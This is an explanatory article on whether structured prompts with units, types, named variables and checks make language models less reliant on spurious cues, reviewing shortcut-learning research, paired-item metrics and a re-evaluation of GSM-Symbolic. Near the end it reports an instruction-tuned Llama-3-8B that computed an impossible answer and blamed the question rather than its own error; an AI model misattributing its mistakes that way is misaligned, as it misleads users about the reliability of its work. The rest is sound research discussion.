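# Do structured prompts with explicit units, types and checks make language models more robust to spurious cues?

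## What is a spurious cue, and what does a structured prompt ask for?

A large language model learns to produce text from an enormous body of human writing, in which certain surface features often appear with certain answers. For example, the word "more" in a school arithmetic problem often goes with addition, and a short distance usually goes with walking. A spurious cue is a feature that often accompanies an answer without making it correct. A model that relies on the cue will be right in the common cases but wrong whenever the cue suggests an incorrect answer.

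One proposed remedy is a structured prompt, which requires the response to include named parts, such as the given quantities with their units, what must be found, the steps and a check. Writing these down is meant to make the model less likely to base its answer on a surface feature, much as a penalty during training discourages brittle solutions.

Suppose a math problem reads, "Ana has 3 kg of flour, 500 g more than Ben. How much flour does Ben have?" Ben has 500 g less than Ana, so the answer is 3,000 g − 500 g = 2,500 g. Someone could easily add the numbers without converting the units and get 503, or convert correctly but read "more" as "add" and get 3.5 kg.

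### Cues, heuristics and shortcut learning

"More" in the flour problem is a lexical cue, a spurious cue made up of particular words. Other spurious cues come from the situation a prompt describes. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a question that spread online in February 2026: should someone who wants to wash a car walk or drive to a nearby car wash? Only driving works, because the car has to be there. When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven open-weight models they measured (models whose parameters anyone can download) preferred walking in every phrasing of the question.

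Grammar can also be a spurious cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a model that answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sentence pattern. The word "Paris" alone might produce that answer, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

A heuristic is the rule of thumb that a model's answers appear to follow, such as "more means add" or "near means walk". Li and colleagues define reliance on a cue by the choices a model makes, and they claim nothing about its internal computation. Some heuristics have nothing to do with wording. For example, *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes models' addition errors to writing numbers from left to right and looking only one digit ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, which suggests no carry into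 the hundreds, so the rule gives a number beginning with 3. But the units sum to 12, which carries 1 into the tens and then 1 into the hundreds, so the answer is 402.

Researchers call the process behind such rules shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. The classic language example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it also contains every word of the hypothesis. A model that predicts implication whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words gets the first pair right and the second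 wrong.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS from sentences of this kind and used it to test four models they had trained on MNLI, a standard inference dataset. All four did well on MNLI's test questions. They mostly scored below 10% on the HANS items where the overlap rule and its two close relatives give the wrong answer, though guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, then a leading model, scored 0% on the items that swap subject and object.

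The training data explain much of this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MNLI that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Training aims to lower a model's average error, and with those proportions, learning anything subtler than word overlap lowers it very little. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model can fit them with another shortcut, that negation means contradiction, without learning anything subtler.

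That shortcut also often leads to the right label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often created contradictions by simply negating something. A basic text classifier that saw only the hypothesis, not the premise, labelled 67% of the SNLI dataset correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most frequent label. In the training data used in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), the words "nobody is" appear only in examples labelled as contradictions.

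In their review, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) attribute reliance on spurious cues not only to skewed data but also to the training procedure, which favours simple features and picks them up early, and to model size, since smaller models rely more on such cues. Phrasing a task as a prompt does not remove the problem by itself. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) trained a small model on 16 fill-in-the-blank prompts per label. It scored 98.7% on HANS items where the cue pointed to the right answer and 7.4% where it did not.

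*Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) tested a much closer match to the flour problem, using 500 generated pairs of word problems that differed in a single sentence. One version might state that Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice, and the other that Alice has 3 more apples than Bob. Both call for the same operation, but the keyword "more" in the second version suggests the wrong one. Every model did worse with the misleading keyword, and 20 of the 23 comparisons were statistically significant. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 90.4% to 72.4%, though newer models have since replaced those tested, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models. The likely cause is a skew in the training data, similar to the one in MNLI. In three public collections of word problems, the researchers found 15 comparison problems with a helpful keyword and 3 with a misleading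 one, but this is a tiny sample and they could not inspect the models' actual training data.

Schoolchildren use the same shortcut. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, observes that shortcuts often work on standard problems, which require only a direct operation on the given numbers.

### The parts of a structured prompt

The plain prompt for the flour problem is just the question:

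> Ana has 3 kg of flour, 500 g more than Ben. How much has Ben?

A structured version might read:

> Ana has 3 kg of flour, 500 g more than Ben. How much flour does Ben have? Answer in these parts.
>
> **Goal:** name the quantity to find.
> **Variables:** give every quantity a name and a value.
> **Types:** state what kind of quantity each one is, and whether it is an amount or a difference between amounts.
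> **Units:** give the unit of each quantity, then convert them all to one unit.
> **Calculation:** write the problem as an equation, then solve it.
> **Checks:** confirm that both sides of the equation have the same unit. Put the answer back into the original problem and check that it fits.

Published prompts tend to contain some of these parts. A prompt in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tells the model to identify the target quantity, list the given values in symbols, state a formula, compute, and give the result with its units. *ReFIne* (2025) splits the work into tagged sections, including one for quantities, variables, units and constraints. The model must write that section and a plan before it calculates anything.

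Each part is meant to prevent a different mistake. Named variables should stop a model from combining numbers just because they appear in the problem. In the flour problem, 500 gets the name "difference between Ana and Ben", which makes it harder to mistake for an amount of flour that somebody owns.

A type is the declared kind of a quantity or statement, and it limits which operations are allowed. For example, one can add a mass to another mass but not to a price. Types can also govern reasoning steps. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) borrows a correspondence from logic in which propositions are types and proofs are programs. A step from P to Q then works like a function that takes evidence for P and returns evidence for Q. The step can't be taken without evidence for P, which is meant to prevent unsupported inferences.

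Units narrow the choice of operation, an idea older than today's language models. In *Unit Dependency Graph and its Application to Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*, Roy and Roth (2016) use the example of Isabel, who picks 66 flowers, loses 10 to wilting and puts 8 in each bouquet. The question is how many bouquets she can make. The 66 and the 10 are both flowers, so a solver may add or subtract them. The 8 is flowers per bouquet, so the solver should divide by it to get bouquets: (66 − 10) / 8 = 7. The units don't determine whether to add or subtract the 10, so the solver has to get that from the word "wilted".

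A stated goal should keep the model from answering a similar but different question, such as how much flour Ana and Ben have together. It may also reveal an unstated requirement. Someone who writes "the car must end up clean" is more likely to notice that the car has to make the trip. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) examines such a prompt for the car wash question, with the headings Situation, Task, Action and Result.

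Checks are meant to catch any remaining errors, and how much they catch depends on what they compare. A unit check requires both sides of an equation to have the same physical dimension, and it requires the solver to convert units before combining quantities. The conversion rule is necessary because equal dimensions do not imply equal units, as the formal system in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026) makes explicit. Kilograms and grams both measure mass, so a check of dimension alone would not catch 503.

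| Answer for Ben | Calculation | Same dimension? | Units converted? | Does Ana have 500 g more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 g | 3,000 g − 500 g | yes | yes | yes |
| 503 | 3 + 500 | yes | no | no |
| 3.5 kg | 3,000 g + 500 g | yes | yes | no, she has 500 g less |

The unit check rejects 503 but accepts 3.5 kg, because adding two masses is as valid as subtracting them. A model that fixes only the units in 3 + 500 gets 3.5 kg, which looks much more plausible than 503 but is still wrong. Putting the answer back into the problem exposes the mistake if the model checks it against the original sentence. If the model has already written "Ben = Ana + 500 g" and checks 3.5 kg against that equation, the wrong answer will pass.

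### How written text affects the answer

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token given all the text so far, including what it has just written. If it answers immediately, the probability of an answer is P(answer | question). If it first writes intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought, the probability becomes P(answer | question, steps). A prompt format that asks for such steps can therefore change the answer. For example, once the model has written "3 kg = 3,000 g", it continues from text that contains 3,000.

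The early experiments made this visible by prompting the model twice. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* added "Let's think step by step" to a problem, collected the reasoning, and then prompted the model again for a final answer. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) uses a similar procedure with a request for variables. In its example, the final prompt contains the model's own line "Grace: 125 pounds" and its sum, 125 + 498 = 623, and the model returns 623.

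Written steps pass on mistakes just as readily. If the model writes "500 g more, so add", then 3.5 kg becomes the likely continuation. The word-problem experiments of 2024, which tested eleven models with and without chain-of-thought, suggest how serious this can be. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy on problems with a helpful keyword for all eleven models, and on problems with a misleading one for all but the base version of LLaMA2 13B, which fell from 14.0% to 8.6%. But for ten of the eleven it also widened the gap between the two kinds of problem. The chat version of LLaMA2 13B rose from 16.4% to 67.0% with a helpful keyword, but only from 11.8% to 28.6% with a misleading one. Low scores leave little room for a gap, but the gap also grew as a share of the helpful-keyword score, from 28% to 57%. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap shrank, from 9.4 points to 1.4. So more writing did not by itself mean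 less reliance on the keyword, and any benefit from a structured prompt has to come from what it makes the model write.

### Request, constrained decoding and execution

A user can enforce a structure loosely or strictly, and the loosest way is to ask for it in the prompt. For example, one prompt in *DeduCE* (2025) tells a model to return variable names and their numeric values in a JSON object (JSON is a standard text format of labelled fields). A request doesn't force the model to comply, so it may skip the conversion line or write "units checked" without comparing any units.

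Constrained decoding does enforce rules, but only about the form of the output. At every step, software blocks any token that would break a grammar or schema fixed in advance. If the schema requires a number in a field called "ben_mass_in_grams", the model cannot leave the field out or fill it with a sentence. It can still enter either 503 or 3500, since both are numbers.

Under execution, a program outside the model does part of the work. Another *DeduCE* prompt asks the model to write Python code for a problem, which an interpreter can run, so the arithmetic no longer depends on the model's predictions. A type checker can be stricter. The one in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* must produce a derivation, a formal justification, for every expression it accepts, so it cannot accept one that breaks its typing rules. But it works on expressions whose types are already written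 in. In the flour problem, the model would have to supply the types and the plus or minus sign from its own reading of "500 g more than Ben".

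## How can one tell that a prompt has reduced reliance on a cue?

Suppose a new prompt makes a model answer "drive" to the car wash question more often. The model may now take into account that the car has to be there, or the prompt may have made it more likely to recommend driving for any errand. Accuracy on the question rises either way. To separate the two explanations, one can ask whether someone should walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. Walking is now the better answer, and the model will switch to it if it took the car into account but not if it just favours driving.

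Similarly, a prompt that warns "'more' can mean subtract" would probably raise accuracy on the flour problem, "Ana has 3 kg of flour, 500 g more than Ben". On a test made up of such problems, the prompt would look successful even if the model now also subtracted in "Ana has 3 kg of flour, and Ben has 500 g more", where the answer is 3,500 g.

### Scoring answers in pairs

Li and colleagues turn this idea into a set of measures. Each of their items offers a choice between the action that an unstated constraint requires (drive) and the action that the cue suggests (walk). The constraint applies in one version of the item. In the other, an edit to a single fact removes it, and the action that the cue suggests becomes correct. Asking both versions several times gives two rates:

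- pA is how often the model picks the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies.
- pR is how often it picks that same action when the constraint is gone.

Selectivity is S = pA − pR. It is 1 for a model that always follows the constraint and 0 for a model that ignores it, whether the model always walks, always drives or picks at random. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy on the two versions, (pA + (1 − pR))/2 = (1 + S)/2. The rate pR also measures over-activation, which is acting as if a constraint applied when it doesn't. The rate of missing a constraint that does apply is 1 − pA.

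Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| pA (accuracy when the constraint applies) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| pR (over-activation) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Selectivity, pA − pR | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Balanced accuracy, (1 + S)/2 | 0.70 | 0.675 |

A benchmark with only the usual items, where the constraint applies, would show a gain of 20 points. But the new prompt increased "drive" answers even more where driving was wrong, so the model's choice depends slightly less on the constraint than before. Li and colleagues give a formula for the gap between accuracy on the usual items (pA) and balanced accuracy: pA − balanced accuracy = (over-activation − missed constraints)/2. The gap is (0.20 − 0.40)/2 = −0.10 with the old prompt and (0.45 − 0.20)/2 = +0.125 with the new one. Accuracy on the usual items therefore understated the model's balanced accuracy before the change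 and overstated it afterwards.

These tests depend on well-matched pairs, because if the two versions differ in several ways, nobody can tell which difference changed the answer. Li and colleagues, for example, replaced a couch with a lamp in one pair, so that an object too heavy to carry became one that is easy to carry. They let the two versions differ in length by at most two words and required at least four of five human raters to agree on the right action for each version. Grading can also go wrong. When they gave a grading model the constraint and then had it grade answers to the version without one, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

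Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found a similar problem with training instead of prompting. They compared four methods that train a model to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four made two small open-weight models follow wrong hints less often, but correct hints lost about as much influence. The models had learned to give hints less weight without learning to judge whether they were correct. The papers that introduced the four methods had tested only wrong hints, which can't reveal this problem. One trained model also answered D to 54% of the questions that came with no hint, a habit that makes a model look as if it resists every hint that names another letter.

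### Changing the cue instead

Testing for selectivity keeps the cue the same and changes the constraint. Another test keeps the right answer the same and changes the cue, most simply by asking each question with and without it. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), adding one sentence that cited an authority in favour of a wrong option made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, from a baseline of about 22%. A prompt that reduces reliance on the cue should make that difference smaller.

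A cue-strength sweep changes the cue in steps. Li and colleagues asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash at 14 distances from 10 m to 100 km, and computed s = log p(walk) − log p(drive) at each, which is positive when the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should matter. If the need for the car determined the answer, s would be negative at every distance to the car wash. If that need were only one influence alongside distance, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee shop curve, but lower.

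A prompt could lower the curve enough for the model to prefer "drive" at 100 m without making the curve any flatter. The model would then get the original question right while distance affected its preference as much as before, as happened with the one model of the seven that answered "drive". But these sweeps measure probabilities before the model writes anything, so to test a structured prompt this way, researchers would have to sample full responses at each distance.

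Another approach compares accuracy on original and altered problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-examines one such benchmark, GSM-Symbolic. It takes 100 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and creates 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. A model that relies on having seen the originals should do worse on the variants. But the variants also tended to contain larger numbers, and the harder arithmetic alone may explain a drop in accuracy. A prompt can also shrink the difference between the two accuracies by making the model worse at the originals, so a study should report both.

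Research on training often reports worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of test items. The items are usually grouped by whether the cue is present and what the right answer is. Kavumba and colleagues' prompted model averages about 53% over the HANS items where the cue helps and those where it misleads, but its worst-group accuracy is 7.4%. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, measures how often a classifier gives the cue's usual label when the cue is present but that label is wrong. It compares this rate with the rate without the cue, because some of those errors would have happened anyway.

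With paired items, the two groups are the two versions, so worst-group accuracy is the smaller of pA and 1 − pR. In the invented example it falls from 0.60 to 0.55, and S falls too. But the two measures can move in opposite directions. If pA rose from 0.60 to 0.70 and pR from 0.10 to 0.25, worst-group accuracy would rise from 0.60 to 0.70 while S fell from 0.50 to 0.45. Such a prompt improves accuracy on the harder version by pushing the model towards one answer.

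### Controls for a prompt study

Even a rise in S does not show that the structure caused it, because a structured prompt is also worded differently, is longer and makes the model write more. Any of these might raise S.

A structured prompt may help only because it changes the wording, and comparing it with a plain rewording of the original prompt can test this. Długosz and colleagues tested such a rewording alongside a structured prompt with the headings Given, To find and Solution. If the rewording works as well as the structured prompt, the headings are probably not what helped.

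To rule out length as the explanation, a study needs an unstructured prompt that is just as long. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses five paraphrases of a generic prompt, each longer than the average prompt it tests. An even better control keeps the format and replaces only the content, like a placebo in a drug trial. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), putting French–English vocabulary before English test questions seemed to improve a small French model's scores by 5 to 9 points on three tasks. With the answer template held constant, the relevant vocabulary added 2.33 points and random, unrelated entries added 2.60, so the content made no difference.

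A placebo for the flour prompt might ask for headings such as Setting, People and Summary, which require some writing but are unrelated to units or types. The model should also write about the same amount under both prompts, since chain-of-thought can raise accuracy without any special headings. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of how small models repair code, uses both a placebo and a matched limit on output. Li and colleagues apply the same principle to a single clause, comparing "the couch is far too heavy to carry" with "the couch has a light gray fabric cover", which is about as long but irrelevant.

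A study also needs several templates for each kind of prompt, because one wording may be unusually good or bad. Li and colleagues used one wording per prompt and accept that their results apply only to those wordings. Studies should vary the cue as well. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, two of the training methods worked well when the hint came before the answer options but removed less than a tenth of the hint's influence when it came at the end.

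*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) ran nine prompts nine times each on three programming tasks. Prompt 6 had the highest average score, 47.5 out of 100, but Prompt 4 beat it on one task by 34.2 to 26.9. Prompt 6's median on that task was only 20, the same as most of the other prompts, so a few good runs had raised its mean. A single run of each prompt could have produced almost any ranking.

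Repeated sampling reduces this kind of luck, but if a model gives an answer half the time, ten samples still estimate that rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) takes ten samples with a cue and ten without, and uses wide thresholds to allow for this noise. It counts a cue as effective if it raises the rate of the suggested answer by at least 50 points, counts it as ineffective if it changes the rate by at most 15, and excludes everything in between.

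Sampling more answers to each question can't replace testing more questions. Seven answers to each of 100 questions are not 700 independent observations, because all seven depend on how hard their question is. Treating them as independent inflates the units of analysis, which makes chance results look significant (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population. On that view, a study of prompts has to show that an effect would hold for other questions of the same kind.

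### Comparing two prompts directly

A prompt has reduced reliance on a cue if the cue matters less under it than under another prompt. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction between prompt and cue. If the cue lowers accuracy by E₁ under the first prompt and by E₂ under the second, the interaction is E₁ − E₂. With paired items, the change in S serves the same purpose. In the invented example, that change is 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05. A study would report it with a confidence interval, preferably after comparing the prompts question by question.

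Many researchers instead test the cue's effect separately under each prompt and mistakenly treat a difference in significance as evidence that the effects differ. Suppose a cue lowers accuracy by 25 points under a plain prompt and by 10 under a structured one, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is significant (p = 0.012) and the second isn't (p = 0.32), but the difference between them is 15 points, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 if the two estimates are independent. A difference of 1.1 standard errors could easily be due to chance, so these results are only weak evidence that the structured prompt reduced reliance on the cue. The two effects and their standard errors come from *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a blog post about this mistake.

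The mistake can also occur when the two p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that two identical experiments could give p = 0.005 and p = 0.2 through noise alone. An effect can also lose significance without getting any smaller. If a structured prompt made the answers more erratic and raised the standard error from 10 to 15, a 25-point drop would no longer be significant.

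Researchers in other fields often make the same mistake. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that could show whether a treatment affects males and females differently, and found that only 29% of them tested the interaction. Długosz and colleagues, who argue for better statistics, analysed each prompt separately and did not test whether the drop on altered problems differed between prompts. For one small model, gemma-2b, the drop was significant with the plain rewording but not with the headings, and they suggest that the headings helped the model keep track of which value belonged to which object. A direct test would combine the data from both prompts and estimate how much the drop changes between them.

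Whether a prompt appears to have reduced reliance on a cue may depend on the scale. Suppose a cue lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% under one prompt and from 50% to 40% under another. Both drops are 10 percentage points, but the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) fall from 9 to 4 under the first prompt and only from 1 to 0.67 under the second. S uses percentage points, whereas standard regression models for right-or-wrong answers use odds, so researchers should choose a scale before they see the results.

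### Has anyone tested the whole bundle?

No published study appears to have tested units, types and checks together on paired items, though some have used prompts that ask for most of these. A prompt in *ELPO* (2025), written for GSM8K, tells the model to label each quantity with its unit, define variables and verify the result. *DLPO* (2025) and *Rule-Guided Feedback* (2025) contain similar instructions, and *VerityMath* (2023) puts unit checks into the programs that models write for word problems. But a higher score on ordinary problems could not show that a model relies less on cues. The *ELPO* prompt might even increase that reliance, because it also tells the model to pay close attention to key terms such as "leftover" and "total".

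*AI Buckingham* (2026) tested three models on ten physics and engineering cases, each in an original version and one that described a quantity instead of naming it. The models had to identify the relevant quantities and their units, and a second model checked the units against reference records. Ten repetitions made 600 trials in total. The correct answer is the same in both versions, so the experiment tests whether a model still answers correctly when the wording is unfamiliar. It can't measure selectivity, which needs an edit that reverses the answer.

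*Typed Chain-of-Thought* comes closest to the full bundle. It had GPT-5 write solutions as typed steps with units, used a program to check them, and took a majority vote among the solutions that passed. On 199 GSM8K problems, this scored 69.8%, compared with 19.6% when the model gave only an answer. Of the solutions that passed the checks, 87.2% were correct, against 40.9% of those that failed. But 63.5% of all the solutions, passed or failed, were correct, so most of the gain seems to come from writing out a solution at all, which an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt might have achieved too. Like any unit check, its unit rule would also accept 3,000 g + 500 g in the flour problem.

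## Do named variables make answers less sensitive to wording and numbers?

The flour problem is solved the same way if Ana and Ben become Lena and Tom, and 3 kg and 500 g become 4 kg and 750 g, so a model's accuracy should stay about the same. If it falls, the model may have relied on having seen the original problem, or it may have mixed up which number belonged to whom. A prompt that makes the model name every quantity might help in both cases, because the model can work from its own labelled list instead of the problem's wording.

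### The GSM-Symbolic claim and its re-evaluation

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues with 50 variants of each of 100 school problems. They also built a second set, GSM-NoOp, to test problems with irrelevant clauses. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the GSM-Symbolic variants than on the original problems, and they concluded that language models lacked genuine reasoning abilities.

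Długosz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 of those models, all open-weight with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They left out OpenAI's models and added no newer ones, so their results cover small models that are now a few years old. They use the term "variant effect" for a loss of accuracy on the variants.

Their statistical model separates this effect from the difficulty of each problem. For a question made from template t, the probability p of a correct answer follows

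log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + uₜ

V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term uₜ is the difficulty of the template, which an original shares with its 50 variants, so the analysis doesn't treat the 51 versions as unrelated problems. The variant effect is β₁, and e^β₁ is the odds ratio, which is below 1 if the variants are harder. To see how much β₁ could vary by chance, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random with replacement, refitted the model, and repeated this 2,000 times.

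The variant effect was significant for 8 of the 20 models. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, it was significant only for phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model whose score fell from 60.0% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants.

The other models may also have had a variant effect. Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average across all 20. With only 100 originals, a model's accuracy on them has a standard error of up to 5 points, so a real drop of that size could easily fail to reach significance. But the 19 drops are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, every model would do worse on the variants, whether or not it had memorised anything.

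That seems to have happened, because the variants tend to contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues reported no significant increase in their range. Długosz and colleagues measured each question's load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. For example, the load of a question containing 3 and 500 is 0.48 + 2.70 = 3.18, and each extra digit adds about 1. With the standard prompt, a higher load was associated with lower accuracy in four of the eight affected models. For phi-2, each extra digit cut the odds of a correct answer by about a quarter.

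When Długosz and colleagues added this load to the statistical model, the variant effect lost significance for four of the eight language models. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers may explain much of its drop. For gemma-2b, the effect lost significance even though the odds ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49.

The two studies also disagree about individual models. Długosz and colleagues report that gemma-7b lost 24.4 points on the variants in the original study but 0.3 in their own. A copying error may explain part of the disagreement, because their comparison lists the same variant score from the original study for gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the model files have changed since the first study.

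### Four other ways to ask

Długosz and colleagues then tried four other prompts on the eight affected models. Like the standard prompt, each contains eight solved problems for the model to imitate. They differ from it only in the opening instruction and the way the solutions are written.

The first is a plain rewording, which drops "Let's think step by step" and introduces each calculation with a short description. The second adds the headings Given, To find and Solution. Written in that format, a solution to the flour problem might read:

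> **Given:**
>
> Grams of flour Ana has: 3,000
>
> Grams by which Ana's flour exceeds Ben's: 500
>
> **To find:** grams of flour Ben has.
>
> **Solution:** Subtract the difference from Ana's flour: 3,000 − 500 = 2,500

The other two prompts ask for a short Python function, which an interpreter then runs:

```python
def solution():
    ana_grams = 3000
    excess_over_ben_grams = 500
    # subtract the excess from Ana's flour
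    ben_grams = ana_grams - excess_over_ben_grams
    return ben_grams
```

The structured code prompt adds the three headings as comments and describes each variable, but the simple code prompt already requires named variables. Comparing the two code prompts therefore tests the headings and descriptions. Switching from ordinary language to code changes both the naming and whether the model does the arithmetic itself. Comparing the plain rewording with the version with headings is the cleanest test of structure.

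The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent on the originals, then on the variants. An asterisk marks a variant effect that is significant before correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Standard prompt | Plain rewording | Headings | Simple code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 19 → 12.0* | 21 → 10.9* | 12 → 14.5 | 14 → 13.4 | 16 → 13.4 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31 → 22.8* | 24 → 24.6 | 29 → 28.3 | 47 → 40.6 | 43 → 40.6 |
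| gemma-2-9b | 69 → 61.1* | 67 → 61.5 | 72 → 71.2 | 68 → 65.8 | 68 → 67.9 |
| phi-2 | 60 → 39.7* | 45 → 37.0* | 63 → 46.0* | 63 → 66.6 | 66 → 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 → 79.4* | 73 → 72.8 | 77 → 76.2 | 81 → 76.6* | 83 → 80.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36 → 27.5* | 26 → 25.7 | 35 → 29.2 | 41 → 43.4 | 47 → 44.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 → 75.1* | 73 → 68.7 | 78 → 77.7 | 75 → 78.9 | 78 → 79.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 → 47.4* | 21 → 16.6 | 16 → 13.2 | 48 → 55.1 | 49 → 49.9 |

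For five models (gemma-7b-it, gemma-2-9b, Mistral, Mathstral and Llama-3-8B), the variant effect is no longer significant under any of the four new prompts. Since the plain rewording is one of the four, this result does not depend on the headings. Averaged over all eight models, the drop shrinks from 9.2 points with the standard prompt to 4.0 with the rewording and 3.2 with the headings, so most of the change comes with the rewording.

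Even the rewording may have helped less than this suggests. Długosz and colleagues chose these eight models because their drops were significant, and a large measured drop is often partly due to chance. Some of the drops would probably have shrunk under any new prompt. With the simple code prompt, Llama-3-8B scored 7.1 points higher on the variants than on the originals. Memorising the originals can't explain that difference, which gives an idea of how large the effect of chance can be.

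Compared with the plain rewording, the headings raised accuracy on the variants for seven of the eight models, and by 4.8 points on average across all eight. They also raised average accuracy on the originals by 4.0 points. Listing the quantities therefore seems to have made these models somewhat better at word problems in general, but it hardly changed the gap between familiar and altered problems. The headings also make the models write more, and the study has no placebo headings to rule out length as the cause.

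### What happened in individual models

The case for structure rests mostly on gemma-2b, whose drop was significant with the rewording but not with the headings. Even without a direct test, this difference seems to be more than noise, because the 95% intervals for the odds ratio don't overlap (0.13 to 0.51 with the rewording and 0.71 to 3.72 with the headings).

But most of that difference comes from the originals. The headings lowered gemma-2b's accuracy on them from 21% to 12% and raised its accuracy on the variants only from 10.9% to 14.5%. With accuracy on the originals that low, the model had little left to lose on the variants. Gemma-2b is also the most favourable of eight models, and it was chosen after the results were known.

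The larger gemma-2-9b may be a better example. With the headings, it scored 72% on the originals and 71.2% on the variants, both higher than with the standard prompt or the rewording. A prompt that made a model less sensitive to names and numbers should produce this pattern. The evidence is weak, though, because the intervals for the variant effect overlap widely across the three prompts.

For phi-2, the effect was significant with every prompt in ordinary language and disappeared only with code. The prompt with headings still left a drop of 17.0 points, even though it makes the model list and label its quantities. With the simple code prompt, accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, while accuracy on the originals barely changed. Larger numbers were also no longer associated with errors. Długosz and colleagues conclude that phi-2 was bad at arithmetic with larger numbers, which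 an interpreter can do for it.

The only significant drop with code was for Phi-3.5-mini (p = 0.0495). Eight models with four new prompts each make 32 tests, so one or two results like this are likely by chance. The drop was no longer significant when Długosz and colleagues excluded answers whose code failed to run.

A smaller gap can mean that a model got worse at the original problems. Llama-3-8B's variant effect was no longer significant with either ordinary-language prompt because the model mostly stopped answering correctly. Its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% with the rewording and 16% with the headings, and it often returned an empty answer. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it couldn't follow an unfamiliar format and solve a problem at the same time.

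A labelled list can also be correct and still not help. In one problem, a conference starts with 29 engineers and 15 artists, a quarter of the people leave, and 27 engineers stay, so 6 artists remain. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B listed all three numbers under Given with the right descriptions, and correctly worked out that 11 people had left. To find how many of them were artists, it subtracted the 27 engineers who stayed instead of the 2 who left, wrote 11 − 27 = 16, and ended with −1 artists. Its output described this result as impossible but attributed the error to the question.

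### QuaSAR, a more elaborate naming prompt

The Given heading asks for names and values but leaves the rest of the solution in ordinary language. A prompt from Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions*, goes further. They call the method QuaSAR, and it has four steps:

1. **Abstraction:** list the variables, constants and predicates (relations between quantities) that matter.
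2. **Formalisation:** restate the question with these symbols, mixed with ordinary language.
3. **Explanation:** solve the restated question step by step.
4. **Answer:** give the result in a fixed form.

In one of their examples, a fog bank covers 10 miles of a city every 75 minutes until the wind speed halves after an hour. The task is to find how long the fog takes to cover a quarter of the city, which is 72 miles across. In the abstraction step, GPT-4o names the target distance (18 miles), the initial speed (2/15 of a mile per minute) and the halved speed (1/15). The formalisation splits the calculation at 60 minutes. The fog covers 8 miles in the first hour and takes another 150 minutes to cover the remaining 10, for a total of 210 minutes. A solver who ignored the change in speed would divide 18 miles by the initial speed and get 135 minutes.

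Ranaldi and colleagues print a wrong chain-of-thought answer to the same problem, but it isn't a fair comparison because GPT-4o's output includes a reference to an instruction to give a wrong final answer.

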